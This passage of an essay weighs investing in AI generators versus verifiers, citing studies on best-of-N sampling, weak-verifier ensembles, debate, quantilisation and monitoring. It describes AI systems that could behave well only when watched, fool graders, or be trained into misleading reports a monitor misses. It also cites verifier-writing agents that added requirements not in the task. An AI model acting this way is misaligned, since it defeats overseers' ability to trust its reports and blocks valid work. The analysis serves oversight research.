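Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 answers to each problem. On competition mathematics, a small Llama-3 model produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. The best of three common methods for picking an answer, which included a reward model and a majority vote, was right on only 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, most of the problems it got wrong therefore had a right answer among the samples.

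Those right answers could have been lucky guesses, with no sound reasoning for a verifier to recognise. But Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to easier school problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%, so a better verifier would probably have had sound reasoning to recognise. Sampling more attempts helped where software tests could check each one. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

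Software tests also let mistakes through. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. For some weak models, the programs that passed the ordinary tests worked less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many times they tried.

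The company's example assumes that all questions are equally hard. When they aren't, extra attempts can do harm. In Stroebl and colleagues' simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy. Llama writes a working program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. All the working programs pass the tests, and so do a quarter of the faulty ones. A program that passes therefore works 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. Most easy tasks get a passing program on the first attempt, so about 97% of the tasks that reach a third attempt are hard. If shipping a faulty program costs as much as a working one earns, accepting programs from the third attempt on loses money on average. In the experiments, when a faulty program cost four times what a working one earned, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even when computation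 was free.

### Getting more out of weak verifiers

A company that decides to improve its verifier may not have to train a new one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 existing reward models and language-model judges into a system called Weaver. If verifiers make independent mistakes, the only thing that makes them agree more often than chance is whether the answer is right, so their agreements reveal which of them are reliable. Weaver gives those more weight, and needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and these are averages over four sets of mathematics, science and general questions:

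| How the system chose an answer | Right |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver captured 82% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would have given, without any change to the generator. It had trouble on olympiad problems, where right answers were rare.

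Assuming that judges make independent mistakes is a strong assumption. In data that the Weaver team released, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, which left the quality of accepted answers about the same. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using nine verdicts improved results by at most 4.8 points. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score worked very well on the mathematics problems but reached only about 43% on GPQA, less than a single judge. Weaver's developers report 72%, but on a subset of GPQA and with a newer generator, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a verifier that excels on one kind of question clearly needs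 to be tested again before it is used on another.

Some of a judge's weakness comes from how people read its grades. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the one grade it wrote. In one test, the judge compared a correct and an incorrect attempt to speed up a database query 100 times. Single grades on a five-point scale favoured the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, which is 56% accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. Averaging over 20 possible grades favoured the correct attempt 77 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash used this method to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each task in a command-line set, which raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing a successful attempt when there was one would have raised it to 92.1%.

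How strict a verifier should be depends on how rare right answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates from many studies. In one, a lenient verifier, a language model, accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another, a strict verifier, a reward model, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. With the company's generator, 2.5% of the answers the lenient verifier accepts would be right, against 23% for the strict one. However, the wrong answers used to test the strict verifier were artificial corruptions, which may have been easier to spot. Strictness can also do harm when the generator gets only one attempt. Iyengar found that when a software agent tried each bug once, requiring a verifier's approval cut the share it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

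Verifiers written by AI agents can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 combinations of models and software, and the verifiers from every combination were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections examined came from verifiers that rejected everything. The agents that wrote these had added requirements that were not in the task, then either tested the verifier only on solutions that met those requirements or never checked that it could accept anything.

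### The case for better evaluators

Leike would put much of the effort into evaluation. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, such as sport and consumer products. He grants exceptions, mostly in cryptography, but thinks evaluation is also easier in academic research, including AI alignment.

Some tasks are still too hard for people to judge unaided, so Leike wants AI systems to help. In critique assistance, one model points out possible flaws in another's work and a person confirms or dismisses them. In an experiment with summaries, people who read a model's critiques found more flaws, though Leike described the effect as fairly subtle so far. People can also repeat the process, training an assistant on tasks they can judge alone, using it to judge harder tasks, then training a better assistant on those. Leike's main worry is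 knowing which tasks people can still judge with this help. A system that could tell whether people were able to check its work might behave well only when they were.

Debate is a more ambitious version, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which one won. For example, they might debate whether a player can force a win in a ten-turn game whose complete winning strategy is too long for anyone to read. One system claims that the player can and makes that player's moves, while the other chooses the replies. If the claim is false, a perfect opponent will refute it, so the judge only has to watch 20 moves instead of reading the whole strategy. In theory, debate between perfect players lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE.

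In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges answered 60% of the questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program verified their quotations. Debaters arguing about a plan's long-term effects would have no such text to quote. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge can check ten at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the wrong one.

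Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that reward function design should become its own research field, because researchers have worked for decades on algorithms that learn from rewards and much less on which rewards would give a powerful agent good motives. A reward that depends only on visible behaviour gives an agent no reason to avoid lies that nobody will catch. Byrnes points to human social instincts, which make many people feel guilty about things they did in secret, as evidence that other kinds of reward are possible.

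This is a good reason to study rewards beyond the usual ones. But a reward for honest thoughts would need an evaluator that can detect them, and training would put that evaluator under the same pressure as any other.

### The case for better generators

An evaluator can only choose among the answers it receives. In experiments by Brown and colleagues, eight Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so even a perfect verifier would have had no correct answer to choose. Gemma-2B, another small model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, perhaps because it had seen more code in training. Stronger systems also fail on some tasks. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counts 26 that none of the 175 submitted systems solved, though faulty tests, which OpenAI found in its audit of the benchmark, could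 account for some of these.

Better generators also reduce the amount of checking. The company's improved agent produces about ten answers for each one accepted, whereas its improved verifier would have to read about 100. When people do the checking, this difference could be reason enough to improve the generator.

Stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to catch. On the programming tasks used by Stroebl's group, Iyengar found that the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the faulty programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Accepted programs from stronger models can still be right more often, because stronger models write fewer faulty programs in the first place. Suppose the weak model writes a working program 10% of the time and the strong one 90% of the time, and the tests accept all the working programs. At the measured rates, about 12% of the weak model's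 accepted programs would be faulty, compared with about 3% of the strong one's.

This weakens the case for putting all resources into the generator. If the company's agent became right ten times as often but its wrong answers also became three times as likely to pass, 77% of accepted answers would be right, compared with 91% if wrong answers passed as often as before. Once a generator has learned what it can from human examples, further training usually needs some evaluator to determine which of its attempts to reinforce.

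### Improving both together

Since a verifier's error rate depends on which generator's work it checks, some researchers, including Cannell, would improve the verifier and the generator together. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers from a weaker and a stronger Llama model. At a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. After he reset the passing score for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, nine of the 19 did, as expected by chance. Those reward models therefore needed only recalibration, which takes less work than retraining. Ordinary software tests have no passing score to adjust, so improving them requires writing more tests.

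Improving both still requires deciding how to divide the budget. Iyengar addresses the narrower problem of dividing computing power between attempts and checks. He proposes measuring error rates on a small set of labelled tasks and putting them into his formula. On new tasks, the best version of this method came within 0.02 to 0.65 percentage points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. Always using the strongest model, for example, lost about 12 points on mathematics because small budgets were too small for even one attempt. The same approach could guide research spending, but it is much easier to estimate the cost of improving a measured error rate before a purchase than before a research project.

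The generator and the verifier may also share mistakes if they come from similar models with similar training. The verifier then can't recognise some of the generator's wrong answers as wrong, so improving both together leaves those mistakes in place even as the system gets better in other ways. Only labels from outside, such as experiments or expert review, would reveal them.

### Relying less on the evaluator

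Alex Turner drew a different conclusion from the fragility of evaluators. In 2022 he argued against designs in which one part of an agent proposes plans and tries to get high marks from another part that grades them. If a planner meant to clean up a river aims for high marks, a plan that fools the grader is a complete success. A planner that aims for a clean river has reason to avoid ways of searching that tend to turn up plans that fool its own judgement, because choosing such a plan would be a mistake. Turner concluded that an agent can be aligned without containing a grader that withstands every input, and that designers should avoid making agents that need one.

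The argument is persuasive about how such an agent would behave, but nobody knows how to make one reliably. Training still requires an evaluator to give rewards. If inspectors judge the river by its colour, an agent that wants clean water and an agent that wants clear water will get the same rewards as long as clear water is also clean. Turner's proposal therefore removes the evaluator from the agent's planning but not from its training. This is still an improvement, because a planner can search for the evaluator's mistakes, while a trained policy can exploit only those it happens to encounter.

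Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while a researcher at MIRI, keeps the evaluator but limits how strongly the agent optimises for its score. The agent takes the plans that some trusted generator would produce, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the generator, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from the generator alone. If q is 1%, a disastrous plan that the generator would produce once in a million times is picked at most once in 10,000.

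If the ten highest-scoring plans in a million are worthless, an agent that picks the top plan always gets one of them. A 1% quantiliser picks at random from the 10,000 highest-scoring plans, so it gets one of those ten once in 1,000 choices on average. Both the quantiliser and best-of-100 sampling can make a plan at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as a random draw would, but best-of-100 choices score lower on average. If scores follow a bell curve, they average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantiliser.

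The guarantee is only as good as the trusted generator, and it covers a single choice. An agent that makes 1,000 choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has nearly a 10% chance of at least one. The limit also applies to good plans. A brilliant plan that the generator would produce once in a billion times comes up at most once in ten million, so a quantiliser is unlikely to find a plan its generator almost never proposes. This is Gao's complaint about regularisation, with exact numbers. The limit hardly matters for routine work, but it rules out much of what people hope to get from very capable agents.

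### Whether better evaluators serve safety or capability

Work on evaluators often counts as safety research, but a better evaluator is also a better training signal. Kwok and colleagues used their verifier both to choose answers and as a training reward. A simulated robot arm reached the same success rates with about 56% as many training steps, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. A language model learned mathematics about 10% more efficiently, partly because the verifier could still rank attempts when all of them had the wrong final answer. If the company trained its agent on accepted answers, the better verifier would reduce the share of wrong training examples from more than half to about 10%.

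Those figures also support the argument that better evaluators make AI safer. If developers are going to train on whatever evaluator they have, a poor one will both slow them down and reinforce answers that merely pass the check. A capable system can learn from this that passing the check is what gets rewarded. On this view, the dangerous combination is a strong generator and a weak evaluator. People who want AI progress to slow down can reply that the weak evaluator is partly what holds the generator back.

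The case for improving an evaluator depends largely on what it measures. Research funders who care about safety probably get more from evaluators that detect whether an agent has described its own work honestly than from those that measure whether code runs faster. Evaluators of code speed mainly advance capabilities, and developers have strong commercial reasons to pay for them. Honesty evaluators are more useful for safety but less profitable, so they are less likely to be built without these funders.

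It also matters whether developers train on the evaluator. Suppose 10% of an agent's reports are misleading, and a monitor catches nine-tenths of those. Developers then train the agent until the monitor finds nothing. If training removed the reports that the monitor could catch, about 1% of reports would still be misleading. If it removed only half of them and turned the rest into misleading reports that the monitor can't catch, the figure would be 5.5%. The monitor finds nothing in either case. Keeping a second, independent monitor out of training would let developers distinguish the two cases, but they would lose a useful training signal.

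### When nobody can score the failure

This problem becomes more pressing as AI systems take over alignment research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had reduced measurable alignment failures. That is encouraging for failures with a reliable score, because an automated researcher can try many remedies and keep those that work. But a remedy that removes misleading reports can get the same score as one that hides them, and selecting remedies by score alone does not favor the first. If hiding a failure is easier than removing it, more searching could make the problem worse.

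Leike himself raises a version of this objection, that AI systems would have an incentive to produce alignment proposals that look good to people but contain a flaw they would struggle to find. He answers that if alignment research were not easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers could not convince one another of good ideas either, and each would have to come up with them separately. This is a reasonable point about proposals from colleagues who want to be right, but it is less reassuring when proposals have been selected for convincing reviewers.

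The most practical suggestion in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* is to create ground truth by planting flaws. Researchers take a real answer, have a person or a model introduce a subtle mistake, and show a judge one of the two versions without saying which. They can then compare judges with and without an AI assistant to see whether the assistant helps, even on tasks too hard for anyone to mark from scratch. Researchers could test an automated researcher the same way, by planting a hidden failure in a model and checking whether a proposed remedy removes it.

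Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that a judge might learn to detect that somebody had altered an answer without learning what was wrong with it. The test also needs many planted flaws. A judge that finds all of 20 planted flaws could still be missing up to 14% of flaws of that kind, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, the judge would have to find about 300 planted flaws without a miss. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant.
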